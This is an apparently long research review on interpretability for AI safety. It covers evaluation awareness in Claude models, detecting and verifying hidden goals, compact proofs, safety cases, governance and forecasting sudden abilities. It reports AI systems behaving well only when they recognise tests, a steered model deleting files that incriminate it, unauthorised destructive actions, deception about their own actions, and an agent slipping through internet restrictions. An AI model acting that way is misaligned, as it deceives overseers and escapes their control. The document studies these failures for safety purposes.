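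### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The most instructive use of internals so far concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which is a narrower target than deception. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's pre-release tests of that model, describes 100 artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in over 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

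To find out how much the awareness mattered, Anthropic tried to suppress it by steering. The researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, the researchers subtracted the activations for a sentence saying that the assistant was talking to a user from those for a sentence saying that it was being tested. They then steered the model away from each direction and reran the scenarios.

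Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Steering against some of them also brought misbehaviour back, at a rate of 8–9% for the most effective and 5% or less for most. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random directions from the autoencoder, and the model never misbehaved.

In one scenario, the model learns that a compliance scan may uncover its own misconduct, and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, it emphatically refused to delete them and never mentioned a test. With the testing-versus-conversation direction suppressed, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect the model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention it. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion,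 whereas the unsteered model usually does reason about its misbehavior in these scenarios, so the steering may also have damaged its reasoning.

Google DeepMind describes this as a case where the tests had stopped measuring alignment and were measuring evaluation awareness instead, until interpretability researchers fixed the problem. Anthropic concluded only that the model's good behaviour was "partially conditioned" on this awareness, and its results on other tests support this more cautious conclusion.

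| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest misbehaviour with steering | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 temptation scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Scenarios about financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Steering undid most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the temptation scenarios but very little of it on research sabotage, although there the model had mentioned a test every time. Neither result cleanly measures how much of the improvement was due to the model's awareness of being tested. Steering probably doesn't remove all of that awareness, which would make the true share larger, and it may itself cause some misbehaviour, which would make the share smaller.

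The control is also incomplete. The random directions matched the autoencoder directions in strength, but not the vectors made from pairs of prompts, and according to Google DeepMind, one of those vectors worked best. Anthropic also could not rule out that its directions mixed awareness with something closer to ethics, though it thought this unlikely because the pairs of prompts don't refer to good or bad conduct.

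In a separate check without steering, the researchers examined 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among those that did not mention a test, the activity of four awareness-related features predicted misalignment weakly, but better than chance. So the features seem to play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, though they explain little of it.

A model could behave this way without scheming, since, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. The finding still mattered, because a developer who saw only the 0% would have been too confident about how the model behaves in use. However, the problem was first noticed because the model mentioned tests so often in its own text, and studying the internals added a rough idea of how much the problem mattered. Anthropic declined to publish full results from a similar set of tests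 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, because it so often recognised them, according to a passage quoted by Simon Willison.

### What the 2026 system cards report from internals

Anthropic still reports white-box findings in its 2026 system cards, which repeatedly describe models being aware of tests without mentioning it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often tell tests from real use without saying so. Suppressing that awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. *Overview*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested. In May Anthropic reported "some concerning hints" about evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8. In June it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from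 real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Mowshowitz predicts that later models will get better at recognising tests and say so less often. If he is right, counting how often a model mentions a test will become a poor measure of its awareness, and developers will rely more on its internals. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic already underestimates this awareness. It adds that the evaluators are largely models from the same family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. This makes behavioural results harder to interpret. For example, in July Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit, but that result is less reassuring if the model recognised the audit.

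The 2026 cards also contain something closer to evidence of deception. Early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless and unauthorised actions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, reports that other features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes acts destructively in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is aware of transgressing while it does so.

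This could help investigators rule out confusion as the cause of an incident, but the evidence depends heavily on how features are labelled. A feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might be active because the model is hiding something, or because it is considering how its actions would look to someone else. The models in these cases had also visibly misbehaved. Detecting a model that has always behaved well but intends to misbehave later is harder, and these findings do not show that it can be done.

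### How reliable a detector could become

Nanda does not expect current approaches, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems. By highly reliable he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He argues that interpretability methods make errors, that there is no known correct answer to check their results against, and that it is very hard to use them to prove that deception is absent.

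In reply to his last point, one reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another answered that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. A further objection was that the part people think they understand could still contain things they don't, for instance in the exact strength of each autoencoder direction. Running only the understood part seems sound in principle, but researchers are a long way from being able to do it.

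Nanda is not very confident in his forecast, since it concerns research nobody has done yet, and he is equally pessimistic about black-box methods. He concludes that developers should combine many imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he said that "mediumly reliably" finding deceptive AI would be incredibly helpful. Even a detector that missed half of all attempts would make deception riskier for the model. He expects such detection to matter most for systems that are powerful but not superintelligent, which should be easier to evaluate and control.

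The usefulness of a deception detector depends on how people respond to its alarms. One commenter on the post doubts that anyone could convince others that a model is deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. People would have some reason to be sceptical, because if deceptive models are rare, most alarms from even a good detector could be false. A developer would therefore probably look for bad behaviour to confirm the alarm before doing anything expensive, and a model that was good at hiding might not show any.

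## Verification: showing that a model is safe, to its developer and to others

Verification succeeds when a developer can say with good reason that a model has no hidden goal, and can perhaps convince other people of it. Some of the same tools could be used for both detection and verification. But verification requires far more of them, because a detector succeeds as soon as it finds a hidden goal.

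### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and examines it with a tool that finds such goals half the time and never raises a false alarm. That would be an excellent detector, but if it finds nothing, the chance that this model is dangerous only falls to about 5%. With $p$ for the chance before the search and $m$ for the tool's miss rate, the chance afterwards is

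$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$$

To reduce the chance to one in 10,000, the tool could miss at most about 0.09% of hidden goals. The developer would also have to know that the miss rate was this low, and measuring it directly would take thousands of models with confirmed hidden goals. Researchers still disagree about whether they have any confirmed examples of strategic deception.

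The alternative is to understand the model well enough to rule out a hidden goal in the parts that remain unexplained. This takes far more understanding than finding the cause of one fault.

### Exact transparency

The 2021 essay mentioned earlier imagined that people could read everything a network knows from its weights, an ability it called exact transparency. In its example, the owners of a paperclip factory are considering letting an AI system run it. They inspect the weights, see that the system has for some reason been learning about biological weapons, and decide against it. The essay added that because learning is continuous, developers who kept checking during training could discard a model before it had fully acquired a dangerous skill. This would give people a way to control AI even if they didn't know how to give it the right goals.

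The author had not worked out the details and admitted that researchers were nowhere near exact transparency in practice. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the essay for a newsletter, agreed that transparency could directly help with safety in this way.

Another reader thought the factory example missed a big part of the danger. A competent system can come up with a catastrophic plan after the owners have checked it, once it is running the factory. It can pass the check without deceiving anyone, because at that point it has no such plan.

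This reply is strong, and it would still apply if the owners could read the weights perfectly. If a system can plan, its weights contain a method for making plans, but a complete description of that method doesn't list every plan the system will make. Knowledge is also a poor sign of danger. A model that is useful for medical research will know a lot about pathogens, so a developer who discarded every model with dangerous knowledge would discard many useful ones.

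The owners would need to check for a property that rules out catastrophic plans in advance. The reader who raised the objection suggested properties of the program itself, such as myopia, which roughly means that a system optimizes only for the immediate results of its actions. Checking for such a property might avoid having to describe every input the system could receive, which is the main obstacle to formally verifying general systems. But someone would still have to work out what myopia corresponds to in a neural network's weights, so this proposal depends on interpretability too.

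### Best-case and worst-case transparency

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Researchers have best-case transparency when they can pick a piece of a model, usually one that is easy to interpret, and explain what it does. They have worst-case transparency when they can answer a question about the entire model, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm anywhere. One reader suggested that "partial" and "comprehensive" would be clearer names.

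The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let $D(c)$ mean that component $c$ is dangerous. Best-case work can establish $\neg D(c)$, "not dangerous", for the components someone has studied. Safety requires

$$\forall c \; \neg D(c)$$

which means that no component is dangerous. Even this understates the task, because Hubinger points out that deception could arise from interactions between components that people understand individually. A model with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs of them, before anyone considers larger groups.

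Hubinger orders the problems roughly from easier to harder. He thinks researchers are most likely to succeed at the first, best-case inspection, because he sees no obstacle except scale. But he does not think it would do much to solve alignment directly. Deception might be in parts of the model that nobody had understood, and a model that knew about the tools could make itself harder to catch by rarely thinking about deception.

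The fourth item on Hubinger's list is worst-case inspection of models that aren't trying to evade it. The tools would only need to work on the models that ordinary training produces, and developers could choose designs that are easier to read. Researchers might get there by understanding a model piece by piece until they had covered all of it, though Hubinger expects it to be easier to train models to be transparent throughout. In 2022 he saw very little progress on either approach.

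Deceptive models don't appear until the seventh level. Hubinger suspects that the only real chance of ruling out deception in such a model is to understand how training produced it. One reader found this intuition a brittle reason not to treat inspecting finished deceptive models as a separate problem. But if Hubinger is right, a single inspection before deployment comes too late, and developers should collect evidence throughout training.

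### Proving something about a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn an understanding of a model into a mathematical guarantee about it. Their model takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They used four numbers because checking every case was not feasible with longer lists. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average the copies answered correctly 99.92% of the time.

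Each copy is a transformer with one layer and 8,320 weights. The researchers reverse-engineered one of them and confirmed that the others work similarly. The model gives every number in the list a share of its attention, and a number's share is, on average, about 3.4 times that of a number 1 smaller. It then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares, so the largest usually dominates. If the list is 5, 20, 41 and 12, nearly all the attention goes to 41. If the list has one 41 and three 40s, the average implies that 41 gets only about 53%. The copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of lists.

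The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound $b$ on the model's true accuracy $\bar{s}$, the share of all possible lists on which it gives the right answer:

$$\bar{s} \geq b$$

Each proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Most of the length of a proof comes from running the program, so the researchers measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

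The brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ (nearly 17 million) lists. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs grow. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments could receive about $10^{47}$ different ten-fragment prompts.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of the numbers' contributions. To cover the list 5, 20, 41, 12, it checks simpler lists with the same largest number and the same last number but at most one other value, such as 5, 5, 41, 12 and 20, 20, 41, 12. If the model gets all the simpler lists right, it must also get the original list right. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power, so the researchers call this the cubic proof.

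The sub-cubic proofs are shorter still and use the rest of the explanation. The last number in the list has little effect on how the model divides its attention, and small numbers receive hardly any, so a proof need not check each small number separately. It can assume that the list contains whichever one would push the model furthest toward a wrong answer.

| Proof | Use of the model's mechanism | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 models) | Arithmetic operations (estimated) |
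|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 99.92% | $2^{47}$, about 141 trillion |
| Cubic | Splits the model into separate paths | 95.3% | $2^{25}$, about 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Uses the full explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$, about 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | Uses most of the explanation | 34.9% | $2^{21}$, about 2 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the work by a further factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Researchers often test an explanation by removing the parts of a model that it doesn't cover and checking whether the model still performs well. A proof is a much stricter test because it has to assume that those parts behave in the worst possible way.

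Better understanding can recover some of the loss. Suppose one part of a calculation contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10, so the total is always 0. A proof that finds the lowest value of each part separately gets $0 + (-10) = -10$, because it uses $y = 0$ in the first part and $y = 10$ in the second. If the researchers know that the second part depends almost entirely on $y$, they can add its average value for each $y$ to the first part before finding the minimum, which in this example gives exactly 0. In the real proof, the same method doubled the guaranteed accuracy with roughly the same amount of computation.

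The researchers also compared proofs of equal length across the 151 models. One group of proofs treats the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number. These proofs gave tighter guarantees for models in which this was closer to the truth. So a proof can also test an explanation, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method. A good explanation should produce a strong guarantee from a short proof.

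### How far this is from a frontier model

Work on compact proofs has continued, and *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later papers, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). But the method is still very far from handling large models. A model with 100 billion weights is about 12 million times as large as the one Gross and colleagues studied. Although their model lacked several standard parts of a language model, they could not find a much shorter proof for the copying step.

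Loose error bounds may be a worse problem than size. When the researchers approximated the combined calculation that determines attention, the error was small. But when they approximated each of its matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. In practice errors tend to cancel. Ten thousand independent errors of size 1 typically add up to around 100, but a proof has to allow for 10,000 unless it establishes why they cancel.

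Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability research would not remove the obstacle, because there would be no hidden structure to find. They suggest settling for guarantees that assume errors behave typically. Those might work well for ordinary performance. But when the worry is that a model behaves badly only in very unusual cases, the main attraction of a proof is that it covers those cases, and these guarantees would not.

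The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 lists for which it doesn't show that the model answers correctly, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average. This is a good result for finding the largest of four numbers. But a developer worried about deceptive alignment would want to know about those remaining cases, because misbehaving on one input in a million would barely lower a model's average accuracy. The method can handle any property that someone can specify formally, but nobody has formally specified "does not help to cause a catastrophe".

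### What a safety case would ask of interpretability

Developers will have to make decisions without proofs, and a safety case is one way to justify those decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they apply.

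How much a safety case needs interpretability depends on the argument it makes. For current systems, *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests arguing that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Ordinary capability tests can supply most of the evidence for this, though an auditor might examine the model's internals to check whether it was deliberately underperforming. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its developer has to argue that it would not do so or that other safeguards would stop it. An argument that relied on secure containment might need no interpretability, while one that relied entirely on the model being aligned would need something close to worst-case transparency.

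The scope of evidence from a model's internals is especially hard to establish. Further training changes the weights, so what an inspection finds in one version may not apply to a later one. A developer relying on this evidence during a training run would have to repeat the inspection or show that the relevant part of the model had not changed.

Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in late 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that a safety case for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

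The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main safeguards as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would fix training tasks that reward cheating, strengthen the sealed environments where models run, and watch for misaligned actions. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a separate staff member would write a dissent identifying flaws in the safety argument, and each senior leader reviewing it could veto the training run. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the argument holds.

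None of the measures Mowshowitz outlines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* requires anyone to examine activations, but at least one could benefit from it. OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that would block a run. The steering tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that a threshold based only on what the model writes could miss this recognition. Interpretability would help to establish how far such evidence can be trusted, which is much easier than proving that a model has no hidden goals.

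Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's full list is good, but that following all of it would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident if the model strategically abandoned it. This rule would be hard to apply by looking only at the model's actions, since an abandoned attempt may leave traces only in its reasoning or internals.

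By November 2026 OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing. Its account of monitoring focuses on how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This approach is sensible given what interpretability can currently show, but it means the safety case could weaken if models learned to escape their environments or stopped writing down their reasoning.

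### Evidence that outsiders could check

A developer may trust its own safety case while outsiders have no reason to. One argument for interpretability is that it could help solve this problem, and so help companies and governments coordinate. Two companies might each be willing to slow down, or spend more on safety, if the other did the same. But if neither can check what the other is doing, the more cautious one risks falling behind. Evidence from inside the models, if outsiders could understand and test it, might let the companies make an agreement and know that both were keeping it. Governments could use similar evidence to license models or check compliance with a treaty.

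InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes how OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that year. The pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI now proposes shared capability thresholds. A company whose model was about to pass one would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model.

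Interpretability could supply some of that evidence, but OpenAI could not use it to find out whether a rival had paused, because that depends on what the rival's computers and staff are doing. An inspector could learn everything about one model without discovering that the company was training another. The inspector would also need to know that the company was using the model it had handed over.

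Even simple measurements are difficult to share in a form that outsiders can check. OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has published figures for its own models. InfoCom reports that these come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity is far less open to interpretation than the label on a sparse autoencoder direction. A compact proof would avoid disputes about labels, since anyone with the model's weights could run the program and get the same bound, but companies and governments have strong reasons to keep those weights secret.

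Outside auditors can get around some of this secrecy because they need not be competitors. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

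The agreements give the assessors access to some internal resources, but Mowshowitz points out that this is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo plans to publish two reports, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can conclude. Still, a rival or a regulator might have to take the assessor's word for the most important findings.

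### How many steps have to work

Shah has objected that the coordination story requires many steps to all work. With two rival companies, the tools have to give a correct answer, both companies have to let outsiders use them, and the outsiders have to inspect the right models. The outsiders then have to persuade people who don't understand the methods, and those people need to have the power to slow development and actually use it. If each of these six steps independently had an 80% chance of working, the chance that all six would work would be about 26%. At 60% each, it would be under 5%.

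The steps are probably not independent. A clear demonstration that a widely used model was scheming might both persuade politicians and make companies more willing to allow inspections. Even a 5% chance of success can be worth pursuing if success would prevent a catastrophe. Still, given the objection, a researcher might reasonably prefer debugging or detection, which can benefit one developer without anyone else's cooperation. Shah does see some value in interpretability for governance. In his comments on the 2021 essay, he suggested that transparent systems would probably make a "right to an explanation" possible, and that this would be useful even if AI systems were trying to help their users.

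The events of 2026 support Shah's caution, because companies began to act on evidence that didn't come from interpretability. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. It had paused other training after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body by early 2027. These steps followed visible misbehaviour, which people can understand without knowing about activations. They are weak evidence of what would happen if the only sign of danger came from a model's internals, which is the situation where the coordination argument would matter most.

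### Whether laws and accords ask for it

Existing rules seem to leave the choice of evidence largely to developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under California's law on frontier AI and the EU AI Act. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. Neither law appears to require evidence from a model's internals, although a developer could include it in a risk assessment.

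The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these depends on interpretability. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. If so, giving Goodfire access to model internals is OpenAI's way of carrying out a general promise about auditing, and another signatory could choose auditors who only test behaviour.

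OpenAI also wants international standards, which it hopes could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). For interpretability, a useful definition would have to state how often a method misses a planted flaw, how often it raises a false alarm, and which versions of a model a result covers. Regulators could then require such evidence without judging each explanation of a network themselves, but researchers would first have to produce methods with error rates good enough for a standard.

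## Forecasting: predicting what later systems will be able to do

Verification is about a model that already exists. Developers and governments also have to prepare for models nobody has built yet, and some researchers think that understanding present models would help. They make three separate claims:

- Understanding present models would help people judge whether present methods can produce general AI at all.
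- Measurements inside a model can warn that it is about to gain a new ability suddenly.
- Evidence from inside models can confirm or refute theories of how AI becomes dangerous.

Evidence for one of these may not support the others. For instance, a warning in the middle of a training run does not help us judge whether AGI is five years away or fifty.

### Whether present methods will scale to general AI

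Forecasts based on computing power estimate when developers will have enough of it to train a general AI. The 2021 essay mentioned earlier argued that these forecasts depend on the doubtful assumption that today's algorithms and the available data would then be enough.

The universal approximation theorem may support the assumption less than it seems to. It implies that for any ability (within some limits) there is a neural network that has it. But training does not search through all possible networks. It starts from one set of weights and changes them in small steps that depend on the data, so it follows a single path. Perhaps nearly all such paths miss the networks that are generally intelligent, even though those networks exist.

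The essay called one version of this worry the "hard paths hypothesis", the idea that only rare training sequences lead to general intelligence. For example, perhaps a model can learn to solve contest math problems only if it can already do arithmetic perfectly, and otherwise gets stuck. If general intelligence works the same way, developers may have to discover an unknown number of things about what to teach and in what order, and AGI could be much further off than the computing forecasts suggest. The essay's author hoped that studying GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would help people judge whether learning to predict text could ever be enough for general intelligence.

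Rohin Shah agreed with much of the essay but not with this part. He wrote that to improve timeline forecasts, he would study many other things first, starting with the inputs to a draft report that forecast AI timelines from computing power. He was also less uncertain than the author about whether present methods would scale. Many measures of performance were improving predictably, and he expected this to continue. He didn't see current systems' lack of some ability, such as causal reasoning, as evidence against this. Another reader objected that the essay's argument would justify any research into how trained models work, including pure theory, so it wasn't a reason to choose interpretability in particular.

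Research on training has since produced some evidence about hard paths, though little of it required interpreting a network. Barez and colleagues describe work in which poor data early in training caused permanent deficits, while equally poor data later did not, so order can matter, as the hypothesis requires. But language models trained from different random seeds (the numbers that set the random elements of a training run) mostly acquire their abilities at similar stages, although a few runs go quite differently. Neither result comes close to settling whether ordinary data leads to general intelligence.

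Shah's advice looks good in hindsight. Language models did become good at contest mathematics, and people could follow their progress through test scores. Developers got there partly by changing how they train models, as a defender of the hypothesis could point out, but there is no sign that they found the new methods by studying GPT-3's internals.

### Sudden abilities, real and apparent

The claim about sudden jumps is easier to test. As a model gets larger or trains for longer, its loss (the error score that training minimises) usually falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. This is a problem for safety testing because a model that lacks a dangerous ability when tested might gain it with slightly more training.

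Some of these jumps come from the way people score the model. Suppose a ten-word answer counts as correct only if every word is right. If the model's chance of getting each word right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from about 0.1% to 35%. Anyone who scored individual words would have seen the improvement coming, without looking inside the model. But researchers have also found sharp changes in models' internals and in scores that can register gradual improvement, so scoring can't explain every case.

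### Grokking: a jump with a gradual cause

The best-understood example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to almost 100%.

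The researchers then worked out what the finished network was doing. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and gives each possible answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of waves. Leaving out the weights, this is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ takes only the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the researchers call the key frequencies. For the right answer every cosine equals 1. A wrong answer can do well at one frequency but not at all of them. For 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 gets 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35.

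With this explanation, the researchers could measure how far the circuit had developed at each point in training, using two metrics. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss with only the key frequencies kept in its output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task. *Excluded loss* is the network's loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead of memorization.

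| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit formed gradually, well before the network's accuracy jumped. Accuracy jumped during the later cleanup phase, when weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights during training) removed the memorised answers.

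### Why the measures came after the solution

Nobody watching the original run could have used either measure as a warning, because calculating them required knowing that the network would use waves, and which ones. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 possible frequencies, and the researchers identified the right five by studying the finished network.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how concentrated the network's weights were in a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which frequencies matter. But this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, along with the jump. Even a measure that rises smoothly in advance can't be used to predict when the jump will happen unless someone knows what level triggers it. The researchers acknowledged that they had no general way to predict the timing.

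The long 2023 rebuttal to Nanda's list of justifications criticised interpretability for explaining things after the fact. That criticism fits this experiment exactly, but it applies less well to later work. Another group explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. According to Barez and colleagues, this account correctly predicted new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data. So an explanation produced after the fact can lead to new predictions. These predictions concerned toy networks, though, and nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

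### Induction heads

Language models can also gain an ability suddenly during training. The induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, depends on components called induction heads. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads form in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training in the models they studied. In the same window, the models suddenly got much better at using earlier text to predict later text, though the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

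To test whether the circuit caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues also altered the network's design so that the circuit could form more easily. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is strong evidence of causation, but the researchers already knew which circuit and which ability to look for.

Later work shows how to predict the timing, and the simplest method doesn't use internals. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted an equation for the number of tokens $N$ at which induction heads form:

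$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size (how many passages the model sees between updates to its weights), $C$ is the length of each passage, and $T$ is a constant. Doubling the batch size makes the heads appear after about 55% more text but 23% fewer updates. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the equation's values correlated with the observed ones at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. A developer could use the equation before training starts. Interpretability research contributed the discovery of induction heads, which had to come before any prediction of when they form.

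An equation of this kind gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used model internals to predict when a capability would emerge in individual runs. The induction circuit needs an earlier component, the previous-token head, which attends to the preceding token. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and found that the ability to copy repeated sequences usually appeared about 975 training steps, or 15% of the run, after this component. An alarm based on the loss curve ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps' notice.

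He then tested the rule on new runs without changing it. It predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and was right for ten out of ten wider models and nine out of ten models trained on a new language. It never raised an alarm on runs he had set up so that induction couldn't develop.

These are the best results so far for forecasting from internals, but they should be discounted somewhat. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* is a preprint by one person, who registered his predictions in his own public repository. The original 30 runs all gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would have been off by at most 875 steps.

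Howe also found two ways to break his own rule. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten runs that could never develop induction. Combining it with an early sign in the model's behaviour stopped the false alarms. When he halved the learning rate (the size of each training step) or the batch size, the delay between alarm and ability more than doubled. The proportion stayed roughly constant, with the alarm coming about 84% of the way to the ability. A revised rule based on this proportion was right in all five new runs.

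### Developmental interpretability

Both grokking and induction required researchers to know what they were looking for. Developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms during training, might avoid this. Its main tool comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn when many settings of the weights do the same thing. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how tightly the data pin down a network's weights. Consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the trained network's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

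$$\text{volume} \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$. If the data fix both, so that the loss is $u^2 + v^2$, the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda = 1$. If the data fix only their sum, so that the loss is $(u+v)^2$, a change in $u$ can cancel a change in $v$. The good settings then form a strip whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The theory also implies that Bayesian learning favors the solution with the smaller $\lambda$ when two solutions have equal loss, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. If real training behaves similarly, $\lambda$ might help to predict which of two equally accurate algorithms a network will learn.

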